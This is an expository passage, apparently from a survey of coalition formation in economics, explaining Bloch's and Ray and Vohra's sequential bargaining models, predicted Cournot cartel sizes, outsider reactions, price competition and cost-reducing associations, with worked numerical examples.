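Bloch can therefore replace the original game with one in which players choose coalition sizes. Player 1 picks a number k₁ between 1 and n, and the first k₁ players form a coalition. The next player in line picks the size of a second coalition, formed from the remaining players, and so on until no players remain. No player has to accept a proposal, and the game ends after at most n choices, so backward induction always solves it. With three Cournot firms, the first firm chooses a coalition of three, because the other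 two would stay separate if it stood alone.

Every symmetric stationary equilibrium of the original game has the same coalition sizes as an equilibrium of the size game. The converse also requires payoffs per member to fall in the order in which the coalitions form, a condition Bloch credits to Ray and Vohra. An invited player then has no reason to refuse, because any coalition it might join later would give it a lower payoff. The seven-firm industry meets the condition, since the lone firm earns 1/9 and the cartel members that follow earn 1/54 each.

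Ray and Vohra give an example with five players in which payoffs rise from one coalition to the next. The first player does best by choosing a coalition of four, whose members earn 1.5 each, while the player left over earns 2, so everyone would rather be left over. A player in the four could refuse to join, make a counteroffer that someone is sure to reject, and hope to be left out of the next coalition of four. Ray and Vohra prove that in their own bargaining game this temptation rules out any equilibrium without delay when players are patient.

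Bloch finds the condition hard to interpret but says that it holds in most economic applications. Ray and Vohra wrote in 2013 that they had not come across an interesting economic or political application that violates it. When outsiders do not affect a coalition's worth, the condition always holds, because a later coalition that gave its members a higher payoff would have formed first.

The size game also gives a nearly unique prediction. If a player always earns different amounts in structures with different coalition sizes, each choice has a single best answer, and working backwards leads to one list of sizes. Ties can produce more than one equilibrium. When the first of five Cournot firms stands alone, the other four earn 1/36 each whether they unite or split up. If they would unite, the first firm earns 1/9 by standing alone, more than the 1/20 it would earn in the full cartel. If they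 would split up, it would earn only 1/36 alone, so it does better to propose the full cartel. Both the cartel of four and the full cartel are therefore equilibrium outcomes. Bloch calls the prediction generically unique because such ties are rare, and derives from it a formula for the size of a Cournot cartel.

Bloch also applies the method to voting. In a game with five players where four votes win a prize, the players line up in random order with members of each coalition next to one another, and the prize goes to the coalition of the player in fourth place. A coalition of four gives each member an expected 1/4 of the prize. Two pairs and a single player also give each member of a pair 1/4, so the first player may propose a pair. Hart and Kurz's 1984 example of a game with no alpha stable structure was a voting game of this type, with ten players and eight votes needed, but the sequential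 game has an equilibrium there.

### Who gets to move first

The size game predicts how large the coalitions will be but not who will be in them, which depends on the order of play. In the seven-firm industry, the firm that moves first earns six times as much as each of the others, and the model doesn't explain why it moves first. Bloch acknowledges that this asymmetry comes from outside the game and suggests looking for equilibria that don't depend on the order.

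Moldovanu and Winter (1995), in *Order independent equilibria*, study games in which coalitions do not affect outsiders. They require that the same strategies remain an equilibrium and give the same payoffs whoever moves first, and they prove that if the strategies are also stationary and involve no randomizing, the payoffs must lie in the core. Kóczy (2009), in *Sequential coalition formation and the core in the presence of externalities*, extends the idea to games in which coalitions affect outsiders. In a modified version of Bloch's game, the order-independent equilibria coincide with a pessimistic form of the recursive core. Bloch's seven-firm outcome is not order-independent, because each firm would earn 1/9 if it moved first and only 1/54 if another firm did.

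## Ray and Vohra's model: bargaining over members and shares

Ray and Vohra's 1999 model lets players bargain over both partners and shares, whereas Bloch's game lets them bargain only over partners. A firm can offer a reluctant partner a larger share, and a firm that others want can hold out for one. Most of the other rules are the same, including the rule that the first player to refuse a proposal makes the next one.

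Letting players bargain over shares removes the cycle that left one of Bloch's three-player games without a simple equilibrium. In that game every pair earned 5, split 3 to 2 by fixed shares. If a pair can divide the 5 freely, the three players become interchangeable, since any two can earn 5 and the third gets 1. Whoever moves first offers a partner slightly less than half. The partner accepts, because refusing would only let it make the same offer one round later.

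### What a proposal contains

Nobody knows what a coalition will earn until all the other players have joined coalitions too. If two of four Cournot firms form the first coalition, they will earn 1/9 if the other two also merge and 1/16 if the other two stay separate. A proposal therefore names a coalition and a division of its worth for every coalition structure that may still result. The pair might agree to split 1/9 equally but 1/16 unequally. The terms can depend only on the final structure, not on who refused whom along the way.

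Unlike in Bloch's game, delay reduces payoffs. Each refusal causes a delay that multiplies everyone's payoff by a common discount factor δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.9 after one refusal and 0.81 after two. Players who bargain forever get nothing. Most of the results concern patient players, whose δ is close to 1.

A protocol, known to all players in advance, sets who proposes first in any group of remaining players and the order in which the others respond. As in Bloch's work, the solution is a stationary perfect equilibrium.

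### Why the shares come out nearly equal

Suppose the players are identical and each expects to earn x whenever it is the one proposing. A player who refuses an offer becomes the proposer one round later, so refusing is worth δx. The proposer therefore has to offer each partner δx and has no reason to offer more. If the coalition has t members and a worth of W, the proposer keeps

x = W − (t − 1)δx,

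and hence

x = W / (1 + δ(t − 1)).

The full cartel of three Cournot firms earns 1/4. With δ = 0.9, the proposer gets 0.0893 and each of the others gets 0.0804. With δ = 0.99, the shares are 0.0839 and 0.0831, and all three approach 1/12 as δ approaches 1. The proposer's only advantage is that a refusal delays agreement, and this advantage disappears as the loss from delay approaches zero. Ray and Vohra thus derive the equal shares for identical players that Bloch had to assume.

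The formula also implies that proposers prefer the larger of two coalitions with the same average worth per member. Suppose a player could earn 1 alone or join a coalition of three that earns 3. With δ = 0.9, the proposer of the three-player coalition keeps 3/2.8, or about 1.07, because its partners accept slightly less than an equal share.

Near-equal division relies on the rule that whoever refuses proposes next. In their later survey, Ray and Vohra let the refuser propose next only with some probability, and otherwise one of the others does. When only the whole group can earn anything, patient players still share almost equally as long as this probability is above zero, but the lower it is, the more patient they must be. If three players divide a sum with δ = 0.9, the proposer takes 36 percent when the refuser always proposes next and 51 percent when the refuser does so one time in ten.

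The rule for choosing proposers matters more when smaller coalitions can also earn money. Suppose any two of three players can share 1. If the player who refuses an offer proposes next, two patient players get about half each. If chance picks every proposer, the proposer keeps about two-thirds and its partner gets about one-third, because a player who refuses may end up outside the next pair. Montero (2021), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, also finds that randomly chosen proposers tend to gain a large advantage, and that equilibrium may treat identical players differently.

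### Working backwards from the last player

When identical patient players divide a coalition's worth almost equally, each proposer wants the coalition with the highest average worth, meaning its worth divided by its number of members. That average depends on what the remaining players do next. Ray and Vohra's algorithm finds the answer much as Bloch's size game does, by starting at the end:

1. If one player remains, it stands alone.
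2. If two remain, compare what one of them would earn alone with the average worth of the pair, and pick the better option.
3. If m remain, consider a first coalition of each size from 1 to m. For each size, use the earlier steps to work out how the others will group themselves, and then calculate the coalition's average worth. Pick the size with the highest average, or the largest such size if there is a tie.
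4. Repeat until m includes all the players, and then read off the sizes of the coalitions that form.

The best choice can depend on which coalitions have already left, so steps 1 to 3 have to cover every possible list of their sizes.

The public-good example with three players shows how this works. Once one player has left, the other two form a pair, because they earn 0.25 each together and nothing apart. The first player can therefore choose between these options:

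| Size of first coalition | What the others do | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Form a pair | 2 |
| 2 | The last player stands alone | 0.25 |
| 3 | Nobody is left | 1 |

The first player stands alone and the other two cooperate. Together the three earn 2.5, although they could have earned 3.

Before anyone has left, payments among the three players cannot hold the grand coalition together. Each player could become the free rider and earn 2, and the grand coalition earns only 3, which is not enough to give all of them 2. Ray and Vohra (2001), in *Coalitional Power and Public Goods*, make this argument about regions that control pollution. Once one player has left, the other two could offer the free rider 2.2 to cooperate and keep 0.8 between them instead of 0.5. The model rules this out because a coalition that has formed cannot expand.

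Ray and Vohra defend this ban for cases where a commitment is concrete, as when a region builds factories without pollution controls and would have to tear them down to change course. If regions can renegotiate easily, they may eventually all cooperate, but one of them has to commit to standing alone first. Until it does, it has no claim to a higher payment than the others.

### How the answer changes with the number of players

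Pollution control provides a longer series of cases. Each region's benefit equals the total pollution control carried out by all regions, and a region that carries out z units bears a cost of z²/2. A region in a coalition of s members counts the benefit to all s, so it carries out s units and the coalition carries out s². Each member's payoff is then the sum of the squares of all the coalition sizes, minus s²/2. With four regions, one that stands alone while the other three cooperate gets 1 + 9 − 1/2 = 9.5, compared with 16 − 8 = 8 if all four cooperate.

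| Regions | Best first coalition short of all | Payoff per member | Payoff if all cooperate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | All together |
| 3 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | All together |
| 4 | 1 | 9.5 | 8 | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 11 | 12.5 | All together |
| 6 | 1 | 25.5 | 18 | 1 and 5 |
| 7 | 2 | 27 | 24.5 | 2 and 5 |
| 8 | 1 or 3 | 29.5 | 32 | All together |

Five regions cooperate fully, but four do not. If one of five regions stood alone, one of the other four would then do the same. The first region would earn 10.5, less than the 12.5 it gets when all five cooperate. With six regions, the five that remain after one leaves do stay together, so a region again gains by leaving. After eight regions, full cooperation next occurs with 13 and then with 20.

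The damage from failed cooperation is limited, because if a very poor outcome were expected, a region could propose the grand coalition and the others would accept. Ray and Vohra prove that in this example the regions always achieve more than a third of the maximum total payoff, and that 100 regions never form more than seven coalitions. No two coalitions have the same size, because two equal coalitions would have done better as one.

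### When patient players must follow the algorithm

The algorithm predicts what players will do only if the bargaining game has an equilibrium in which they make serious offers. Ray and Vohra prove that a stationary equilibrium always exists if proposers may choose at random between coalitions. Players do not need to randomise over the shares they offer or whether to accept. Ray and Vohra say that one of Bloch's games has no stationary equilibrium, even with randomising.

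Randomising is sometimes unavoidable, as this game with three players shows:

| Coalition structure | Worths |
|---|---|
| 1 with 3, 2 alone | 1 for the pair, 0.1 for player 2 |
| 2 with 3, 1 alone | 0.3 for the pair, 0 for player 1 |
| All alone | 0.9 for player 1, 0 for the others |
| Any other | 0 for everyone |

If player 2 leaves, player 1 can get 0.9 by standing alone, so player 3 has to offer player 1 nearly that much to form a pair. Player 1 therefore wants player 2 to leave. It can encourage this by offering player 2 too little to accept, since player 2 then gets to propose and may choose to stand alone.

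If player 2 were certain to leave, player 3 would expect only about 0.1 and would accept a share that small. Player 2 could then pair with player 3 and keep about 0.2, which is more than the 0.1 it gets by leaving. If player 2 were instead certain to pair with player 3, player 1 would have to offer player 3 about half of their joint worth of 1 to win it over. Player 2 could not match that offer and would do better to leave. In the only equilibrium, player 2 therefore sometimes leaves and sometimes pairs with player 3. When players are very patient, it leaves about eight times in nine, which keeps player 3's expected payoff at about 0.2 and makes player 2 indifferent between leaving and pairing.

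Ray and Vohra prove several results about the algorithm for identical players, all of which require δ to be close enough to 1. If every player makes an acceptable offer at least some of the time at every stage, the coalitions that form have the sizes the algorithm gives. A no-delay equilibrium, in which every proposal is accepted immediately, exists if average worth never rises from one coalition to the next, a condition Bloch credits to them. If players do not randomise, this condition is also necessary.

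The condition does not rule out other equilibria. For that, Ray and Vohra use a stricter test. Suppose a cap limits the size of the next coalition, and the proposer chooses the best size under the cap. The coalition after it must have an average worth no higher than the proposer could have had without the cap. If this holds for every cap at every stage, all equilibria are free of delay and lead to the algorithm's coalition sizes.

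The public-good example passes the stricter test. The free rider earns 2 and the next coalition averages 0.25. Capping the size of the first coalition doesn't change this, because the best choice is already a coalition of one. The only outcome when players are patient is therefore a free rider and a pair. The Cournot oligopoly also passes. Ray and Vohra also prove uniqueness for games in which coalitions never lose by merging, but that result does not cover Cournot firms, which often do lose.

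### Refusing to make a serious offer

A player can sometimes gain by making offers that nobody would accept. That is the temptation in Ray and Vohra's five-player example, where everyone wants to be left out of the coalition of four. The full game looks like this:

| Sizes of the coalitions | Worth of each |
|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 6 and 2 |
| 3 and 2 | 3 and 8 |
| 3, 1 and 1 | 10, and almost nothing for the others |
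| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.1, and 3 for each of the others |
| Any other | Almost nothing |

The algorithm gives a coalition of four, whose members earn an average of 1.5, and a singleton. If the first coalition had three members, they would earn an average of only 1, because the remaining two players would pair up and earn 4 each.

If everyone made acceptable offers, a patient proposer would earn about 1.5. If it made a poor offer instead, the player who refused would propose a coalition of four and might leave out the first proposer. Each proposer needs only three of the four other players, so the first proposer can find someone who would leave it out at least a quarter of the time. Its expected payoff is then at least 3/4 × 1.5 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.625. This is more than it would earn from an acceptable offer, so no equilibrium without delay exists.

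In one equilibrium, a single player never makes a serious offer, and the other four form a coalition. The coalition sizes match the algorithm's, and the holdout gets a payoff of nearly 2.

In another equilibrium, with different coalition sizes, players 4 and 5 make only unacceptable offers, always to player 1, while players 1, 2 and 3 make acceptable offers to each other. The three form a coalition and earn about 1 each, and then players 4 and 5 pair up and earn about 4 each. Player 1 would prefer the coalition of four, but recruiting player 4 would leave it almost nothing. The coalition would earn 6, and player 1 would have to give about 1 each to players 2 and 3 and about 4 to player 4. Players 4 and 5 can hold out because each knows that the other will do the same.

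The equilibrium with coalitions of three and two survives even if the singleton's payoff next to a coalition of four falls from 2 to 1. Average worth then no longer rises along the algorithm's path, so there is also an equilibrium without delay that leads to a coalition of four. The game fails the stricter test, because when the first coalition is capped at three members, the best choice is a coalition of three, and the pair that follows averages 4, above 1.5. Ray and Vohra leave open whether every game has at least one equilibrium with the algorithm's sizes.

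Delay of this kind occurs because a poor offer passes the initiative to whoever refuses it. Choosing proposers at random removes that motive, but players may still want to wait. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, studies a game with random proposers in which a proposer may pass and bargaining ends with the first agreement. In one example, a player whose membership lowers a coalition's worth sometimes passes. The more often it passes, the more the other players can expect to earn, so they must be offered more to join, which gives the player more reason to pass. This makes several equilibrium payoffs possible. Evdokimov proves that equilibrium payoffs are unique for a broad class of games in which no equilibrium involves delay, but gives another example with several equilibrium payoffs and no delay.

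### When players are not identical

With unequal players, the coalitions that form can depend on who proposes first. In an example from Ray and Vohra, players 1 and 2 can earn 3 as a pair, all three players can earn 4 together, and every other coalition earns nothing. If player 1 or 2 proposes first, those two form a pair and player 3 gets nothing, but if player 3 proposes first, all three form a single coalition.

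Players 1 and 2 leave player 3 out because it demands slightly more than the 1 that its membership adds to the coalition's worth. With δ = 0.9, player 3 would earn about 1.16 as the proposer, so it will not join for less than 0.9 × 1.16, or about 1.04. When player 3 is the proposer, it can offer the other two about 1.42 each and keep the rest. As δ approaches 1, the shares approach 1.5, 1.5 and 1.

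Equal sharing would change this result. Each of the three players would get 4/3 in the grand coalition, but players 1 and 2 would get 1.5 each as a pair, so they would refuse player 3's proposal in Bloch's game. The grand coalition would not form, no matter who moved first.

Because unequal players can demand different amounts, Ray and Vohra replace average worth with a price for each player. In the simpler case where outsiders don't affect a coalition's worth, each member of the coalition with the highest average worth has that average as their price, so players 1 and 2 have a price of 1.5. Ray and Vohra then take coalitions that include players without a price, subtract the other members' prices from each coalition's worth, and find the coalition that leaves the most per player without a price. Player 3's price is therefore 4 − 3 = 1. The calculation repeats until everyone has a price.

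If outsiders do affect a coalition's worth, the prices depend on which coalitions form later. Ray and Vohra therefore define a rule of coalition formation, which specifies the next coalition for every collection of coalitions that may already have left. The rule determines the final structure that would follow any coalition, and so the coalition's worth and the players' prices. It is consistent if the coalition it specifies is always one the proposer would choose at those prices. A consistent rule always exists, and a finite calculation that starts from the last remaining player will find one.

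Ray and Vohra prove that when players are patient, every equilibrium without delay leads to a coalition structure that some consistent rule produces. All consistent rules produce the same coalition sizes as the simpler algorithm if the players are identical, but they may produce different structures if the players are not. The theorem doesn't cover equilibria with delay, and it doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium without delay exists.

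Ties are also harder to settle when players differ than when they are identical, in which case the larger coalition is always chosen. In another example, player 1 earns 1 alone, players 1 and 2 earn 2 together, the first three earn 2.8 and all four earn 3.6. The prices are 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8, so player 3 appears indifferent about including player 4. With δ = 0.9, however, player 4 would cost 0.8015 and add only 0.8, so player 3 proposes the smaller coalition. Ray and Vohra note that ties would almost never arise if worths were drawn at random, and that each protocol would then lead to a single prediction. They hesitate to dismiss ties for this reason, since identical players are an important case and easily produce them.

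A remaining weakness is that predictions are sensitive to the protocol negotiators follow, which researchers can rarely observe, as Heitzig (2026) points out in *Does the grand coalition form?*. When firms are identical, the protocol affects only who joins which coalition, as in Bloch's game. If firms' costs differ, a researcher may need to know who proposes first to predict whether a full cartel will form.

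## What both models predict for a Cournot industry

In a Cournot industry of identical firms, a coalition's profit depends only on the number of coalitions, so a firm deciding whom to join needs to know only r, the number of coalitions already formed, and m, the number of firms still undecided, including itself. When coalition members receive equal or nearly equal shares, a patient firm in either model looks for the coalition with the highest profit per member. The two models therefore give the same decision rule for this market, except when a firm is exactly indifferent.

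### When the other firms will stand alone

Suppose the next firm forms a coalition of s members and the other m − s undecided firms then stand alone. The market has r + 1 + m − s sellers, and each member of the new coalition earns

1/(s(r + m − s + 2)²).

Each extra member removes a competitor, which raises the coalition's worth, but also takes a share of it. The second effect is larger in a small coalition, because going from one member to two halves each member's share, while losing one of many rivals hardly moves the price. In a large coalition, one more member barely dilutes the shares, and removing one of the few remaining rivals raises the price a good deal. Profit per member therefore falls at first and then rises, with its lowest point at s = (r + m + 2)/3, so the best size must be either 1 or m.

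Only those two options need comparing. A firm earns 1/(r + m + 1)² if all m stand alone and 1/(m(r + 2)²) if all m unite. Uniting is better if

m(r + 2)² < (r + m + 1)².

The right-hand side minus the left-hand side factors into (m − 1)(m − (r + 1)²), so with two or more undecided firms, uniting is profitable if m is greater than (r + 1)² and breaks even if m equals it. At least four firms must remain for a cartel to break even after one departure, nine after two, and sixteen after three. The number rises quickly because every coalition outside the cartel expands when the cartel cuts its output.

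### When enough firms remain for a later cartel

A firm can also stay out and let the others form a cartel. If it stands alone, m − 1 firms remain undecided and r + 1 coalitions have formed, so the remaining firms will form a cartel if m − 1 ≥ (r + 2)². The firm then sells as much as the whole cartel and keeps all of its profit.

The first firm could take partners along, but it would earn less than it does alone. Suppose the first of eleven firms stands alone. The rule implies that one of the remaining ten also stands alone and the other nine unite, so the first firm earns 1/16 as one of three sellers. If it forms a pair instead, the remaining nine firms all unite. The pair then faces one rival and has a worth of 1/9, but each partner gets only 1/18, which is less than the lone firm earns even though the pair has prevented another departure.

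Bloch proves this for any number of firms. Among coalitions small enough that a later cartel still forms, profit per member again falls and then rises with size, so only the smallest or the largest can be the most profitable. A coalition of all m firms earns more per member than the largest of these, and a firm that stands alone earns more still.

Together, these steps give the decision rule:

- If m is below (r + 1)², the next firm stands alone, and so do all the others.
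- If m is at least (r + 1)² but below (r + 2)² + 1, all m firms unite.
- If m is (r + 2)² + 1 or more, the next firm stands alone, and the firm after it applies the rule again with one more coalition formed and one fewer firm undecided.

The rule assumes that an indifferent firm joins the cartel. For the first few departures the ranges are:

| Coalitions already formed (r) | All undecided firms stand alone | All unite | One leaves alone and the next decides |
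|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | up to 4 firms | 5 or more |
| 1 | 1 to 3 | 4 to 9 | 10 or more |
| 2 | 1 to 8 | 9 to 16 | 17 or more |
| 3 | 1 to 15 | 16 to 25 | 26 or more |

### The cartel that forms

At the start no coalition has formed, so an industry of two to four firms forms a full cartel. In a larger industry, firms leave one at a time until the number left falls into the range where all unite. Ray and Vohra state the result as a theorem. If firms are patient enough, every equilibrium has L firms standing alone and one cartel of the other n − L, where L is the smallest whole number (counting zero) for which

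n − L < (L + 2)² + 1.

With ten firms, L = 0 fails because 10 is not below 5, and L = 1 works because 9 is below 10.

| Firms | Standing alone | In the cartel | Lone firm's profit | Cartel member's profit | Equal share of a full cartel | Profit if all compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | – | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/16 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | – | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/25 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 1/9 | 1/36 | 1/20 | 1/36 |
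| 10 | 1 | 9 | 1/9 | 1/81 | 1/40 | 1/121 |
| 11 | 2 | 9 | 1/16 | 1/144 | 1/44 | 1/144 |
| 20 | 3 | 17 | 1/25 | 1/425 | 1/80 | 1/441 |

Bloch gives the cartel's size directly. It is the first whole number above

(2n + 3 − √(4n + 5)) / 2.

This is the four-fifths threshold for a profitable merger, so the firms that move last form the smallest profitable cartel. The last m firms unite if m is at least (r + 1)², where r is the number of earlier coalitions. Those coalitions are all single firms, so r equals n − m and the condition becomes m ≥ (n − m + 1)². This is the merger condition of Salant and colleagues with the trivial solution m = 1 divided out.

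Each member of a cartel this size would rather be one of the firms outside, but the cartel holds because it would collapse if any member left. Take twelve firms, of which the first two stand alone, leaving enough firms for a profitable cartel. If the third unites with the nine behind it, each of the ten earns 1/160. If the third also stands alone, the remaining nine are too few for a cartel to be profitable, so they split up and the third firm earns only 1/169. Bloch explains that firms in his game can commit to staying out, and those that do so early enough leave the rest with no better choice than to cooperate.

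Cartel members gain little from cooperating. In an industry of twenty firms, each member earns 1/425, about 4 percent more than the 1/441 it would earn if all twenty competed separately, and each of the three lone firms earns seventeen times as much as a member. As n grows, the cartel's share of the firms rises towards 100 percent, but the number of sellers, counting the cartel as one, rises too. An industry of a hundred firms has eight lone firms and a cartel of 92, so its price is that of a market with nine sellers, and its output is nine-tenths of what it would be if the price fell to cost.

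The square root in Bloch's formula is a whole number for n = 5, 11, 19 and 29, and the cartel can then have either of two sizes. With five firms, the cartel can have four or five members, because the last four firms earn the same whether they unite or split up. With eleven firms, it can have nine or ten.

Ray and Vohra's model has no such ambiguity, because firms discount later profits. A proposer therefore keeps slightly more than an equal share, and the first of the four remaining firms strictly prefers the cartel. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would earn 0.0280 in the cartel and 0.0278 alone. The first of the five firms stands alone because it can rely on the other four to form a cartel, so a cartel of four is the only prediction for five firms. The tie matters a good deal for the price, because a cartel of all five would sell 1/2, in units of (a − c)/b, while two sellers together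 sell 2/3.

### How outsiders react to a departure

The decision rule also answers the question that the fixed rules could only guess at. Suppose a group leaves the full cartel and forms the first coalition. What the others do depends only on how many of them there are:

| Outsiders | What they do | Sellers | Worth of the group that left | Worth under gamma | Worth under delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
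| 1 | Stands alone | 2 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 2 | Split up | 3 | 1/16 | 1/16 | 1/9 |
| 3 | Split up | 4 | 1/25 | 1/25 | 1/9 |
| 4 to 9 | Unite | 2 | 1/9 | 1/36 to 1/121 | 1/9 |
| 10 to 17 | One stands alone, the rest unite | 3 | 1/16 | 1/144 to 1/361 | 1/9 |
| 18 to 27 | Two stand alone, the rest unite | 4 | 1/25 | 1/400 to 1/841 | 1/9 |

When one firm leaves the full cartel in an industry of three or four firms, the other n − 1 firms split up, as gamma assumes. With four firms, the one that leaves earns 1/25, which is less than the 1/16 it earns by staying, so the full cartel holds. Delta assumes that the other three stay together, which would give the departing firm 1/9, so it wrongly predicts that the firm leaves.

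In industries of five to ten firms, if one firm leaves the cartel, the others stay together, as delta assumes, and the firm that left earns 1/9. With ten firms, gamma puts that firm's profit at 1/121, less than a tenth of what it can expect, and wrongly predicts that the full cartel is stable.

In industries of 11 to 18 firms, neither rule correctly predicts what the outsiders do. After the first firm leaves the cartel, one more leaves and the rest unite, so the first firm earns 1/16. Delta correctly predicts that the full cartel fails, because an equal share of the cartel's profit is at most 1/44, but it overstates what the first firm gains by leaving. In industries of 19 to 28 firms, two more firms leave after the first, which then earns 1/25.

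An analyst assessing only the full cartel could therefore use gamma for up to four firms and delta for five or more. This shortcut fails when several firms leave together, such as four of seven, because the outsiders' reaction depends on how many outsiders there are, not on the size of the industry.

Delta can also overstate how many groups would gain by leaving the cartel. In an industry of twenty, each firm's share of the full cartel's profit is 1/80, and under delta any group of up to eight firms would gain by leaving. In the sequential models, a group of four gains, earning 1/64 per firm, while a group of five earns 1/80 per firm, the same as in the cartel, and every larger group loses. Firms in a group of three earn 1/48 each, slightly more than the 1/50 each earns in a pair, because a group of three leaves seventeen outsiders instead of eighteen and so prevents one further departure.

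### Ten firms in full

In an industry of ten, the full cartel would pay each firm 1/40. The first firm to move can instead form a coalition of any smaller size, and it can work out what the others will do in each case:

| Firms that leave together | Outsiders' reaction | Worth of the group | Profit per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nine unite | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| 2 | Eight unite | 1/9 | 1/18 |
| 3 | Seven unite | 1/9 | 1/27 |
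| 4 | Six unite | 1/9 | 1/36 |
| 5 | Five unite | 1/9 | 1/45 |
| 6 | Four unite | 1/9 | 1/54 |
| 7 | Three split up | 1/25 | 1/175 |
| 8 | Two split up | 1/16 | 1/128 |
| 9 | One stands alone | 1/9 | 1/81 |

Groups of up to four firms would earn more than 1/40 per firm by leaving, while larger groups would earn less. The first firm does best on its own, so it stands alone.

Nine firms, including the second, are now undecided. If the second firm stands alone, the remaining eight are one short of the nine needed to gain from a cartel, so everyone stands alone and earns 1/121. Coalitions of intermediate size do worse, and the members of a coalition of four would earn least, 1/256 each. All nine firms would earn 1/81 each in a single cartel, so the second firm proposes it and the others accept.

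The lone firm and the cartel together earn 2/9, less than the 1/4 a full cartel would earn. Offering the first firm a larger share would not keep it in, because any of the ten could demand 1/9 in the same way. Buyers benefit because total sales, in units of (a − c)/b, are 2/3 instead of the full cartel's 1/2, though still well below the 10/11 that ten competing firms would sell.

### Firms with different costs

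So far the firms have been identical, but small differences in cost can reverse the outsiders' reaction. Suppose there are three firms, and firm 3's unit cost exceeds the other two firms' by a tenth of a − c. A coalition with a low-cost member produces all its output at the lower cost.

If firm 1 leaves, firms 2 and 3 would earn 0.076 and 0.031 as competitors, or 0.106 together. As a merged firm they would earn 1/9, or 0.111, so they stay together. If firm 3 leaves instead, firms 1 and 2 would earn a total of 0.151 as competitors and 0.134 as a merged firm, so they split up. In this industry, the remaining firms therefore behave as delta assumes when a low-cost firm leaves and as gamma assumes when the high-cost firm leaves.

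Currarini and Marini describe a 2013 analysis by Zhao of three firms with different costs, in which the full cartel can be stable under delta only if the two less efficient firms are small enough or the cost differences are large enough. They also report that when firms set quantities of differentiated goods, a merger of three or four firms can survive under delta if the goods are different enough. A firm that leaves expands its output, but buyers do not see its product as a close substitute, so the remaining firms cut their output only a little and leaving is unprofitable.

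### Price competition

The outsiders' reaction also depends on whether firms compete by setting quantities or prices. When a Cournot cartel cuts its output, outsiders expand theirs and take part of the gain. When firms set prices for differentiated goods, such as competing brands of soft drink, a cartel raises its prices and outsiders raise theirs in response, which helps the cartel. Raymond Deneckere and Carl Davidson showed in 1985, in *Incentives to Form Coalitions with Bertrand Competition*, that mergers of any size are profitable in such a market. The four-fifths threshold therefore no longer applies, so small groups of outsiders lose their reason to split up.

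An example with three firms shows the difference. Suppose each firm has no costs and sells 1 − 3p + p′ + p″, where p is its own price and p′ and p″ are its rivals' prices.

| Coalition structure | Profit per firm |
|---|---|
| All separate | 0.188 |
| Two together, one alone | 0.202 for each partner, 0.223 for the lone firm |
| All together | 0.250 |

The full cartel forms in both markets. In the price-setting market, if one firm left, the other two would stay together, because each earns 0.202 that way and 0.188 apart. The firm that left would earn 0.223, which is less than the 0.250 it earns in the cartel, so it stays. In the Cournot market, a firm stays because the other two would split up if it left.

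Even so, price-setting firms may not form a full cartel. Suppose ten firms each sell 1 − 10p plus the sum of their nine rivals' prices. A full cartel again pays 0.250 each. If one firm left and the other nine stayed together, it would earn 0.335. If a second firm then left and the other eight stayed together, it would earn 0.204, compared with only 0.175 in the cartel of nine. In the Cournot industry of ten, the second firm stays because the cartel would collapse without it. Price-setting firms can profitably cooperate in groups of any size, so the threat of collapse does not deter free-riding.

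### Associations that lower costs

Bloch (1995), in *Endogenous Structures of Association in Oligopolies*, applies the same kind of reasoning to firms that cooperate on costs but not on sales. Firms form associations, such as research joint ventures or groups that adopt a common technical standard, and then compete in a market with linear demand. He finds that the associations are unequal in size and inefficient. Yi (1998), in *Endogenous formation of joint ventures with efficiency gains*, examines the linear case, in which each extra member lowers every member's unit cost by the same amount. Yi finds that Bloch's sequential game then leads either to one association of all firms or to two of unequal size.

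The sizes follow from the profit formula. In a market with n firms, a member of an association of size t sells

(A + (n + 1)t − S)/(n + 1),

where A is the gap between the highest price buyers would pay and the unit cost before any savings, measured in units of the saving per member, and S is the sum of the squared sizes of all associations. Profit is the square of this quantity. If the first association has t members and the rest form a second one, a member of the first does best when t is the whole number nearest to (3n + 1)/4, or about three quarters of the industry.

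With ten firms and A = 100, the first firm's main options are:

| Size of first association | Profit per member | Profit per firm outside |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 117 | 46 |
| 8 | 119 | 24 |
| 9 | 113 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | – |

The first eight firms form an association and the other two form a pair. The eight keep the others out because admitting them would lower the newcomers' costs by more than their own. If one of the pair joined, each existing member's cost would fall by one unit and the newcomer's by seven, since it would go from an association of two to one of nine. Yi shows that the same motive can keep firms out under more general demand and costs, and that his main results also hold when firms with differentiated goods compete on price.

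When firms form a cartel, the first movers stand alone because outsiders benefit from the higher price, and the last movers have to cooperate. When firms form cost-reducing associations, the first movers instead join the large group because outsiders face stronger competitors, and the last movers have to settle for the small one.

The assumption that firms are identical matters here as well. *Stable coalition structures with open membership and asymmetric firms* (Belleflamme, 1998) instead lets any firm join any association without the members' consent. Identical firms then always end up in a single association, but firms that benefit unequally may not. In one example, four firms save 1, 3, 5 and 6 units of cost per member, and the firm that saves least stays out while the other three form an association. If the second firm saves 2 units instead of 3, no arrangement is stable, because some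 firm always wants to switch.

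## Other bargaining rules and the reactions they predict

When one firm leaves a Cournot cartel of nine, the models of Bloch and of Ray and Vohra predict that the other eight will stay together. This prediction depends both on the firms' profits and on the rule, used in both models, that a coalition cannot break up or admit new members once it has formed. Other theorists have used the same profits with different negotiation rules.

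### Coalitions that can only break up

In *Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra 1997), all firms start in one coalition. A group can leave to form its own coalition, and some of its members can later leave that one, but firms that have separated cannot reunite. Firms can sign any agreement within their coalition and compete with firms outside it.

An arrangement is stable if no group would earn more by leaving its coalition, given the stable arrangement that would follow. The analyst therefore starts from the arrangement in which every firm is alone, which is stable because no firm can split further, and works upwards. In markets where coalitions benefit from mergers among their rivals, as in this Cournot market, Ray and Vohra prove that a simple test is enough. A coalition structure is unstable if part of some coalition would earn more in a stable structure that further splitting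 can produce. The analyst can also assume equal shares without changing which structures are stable.

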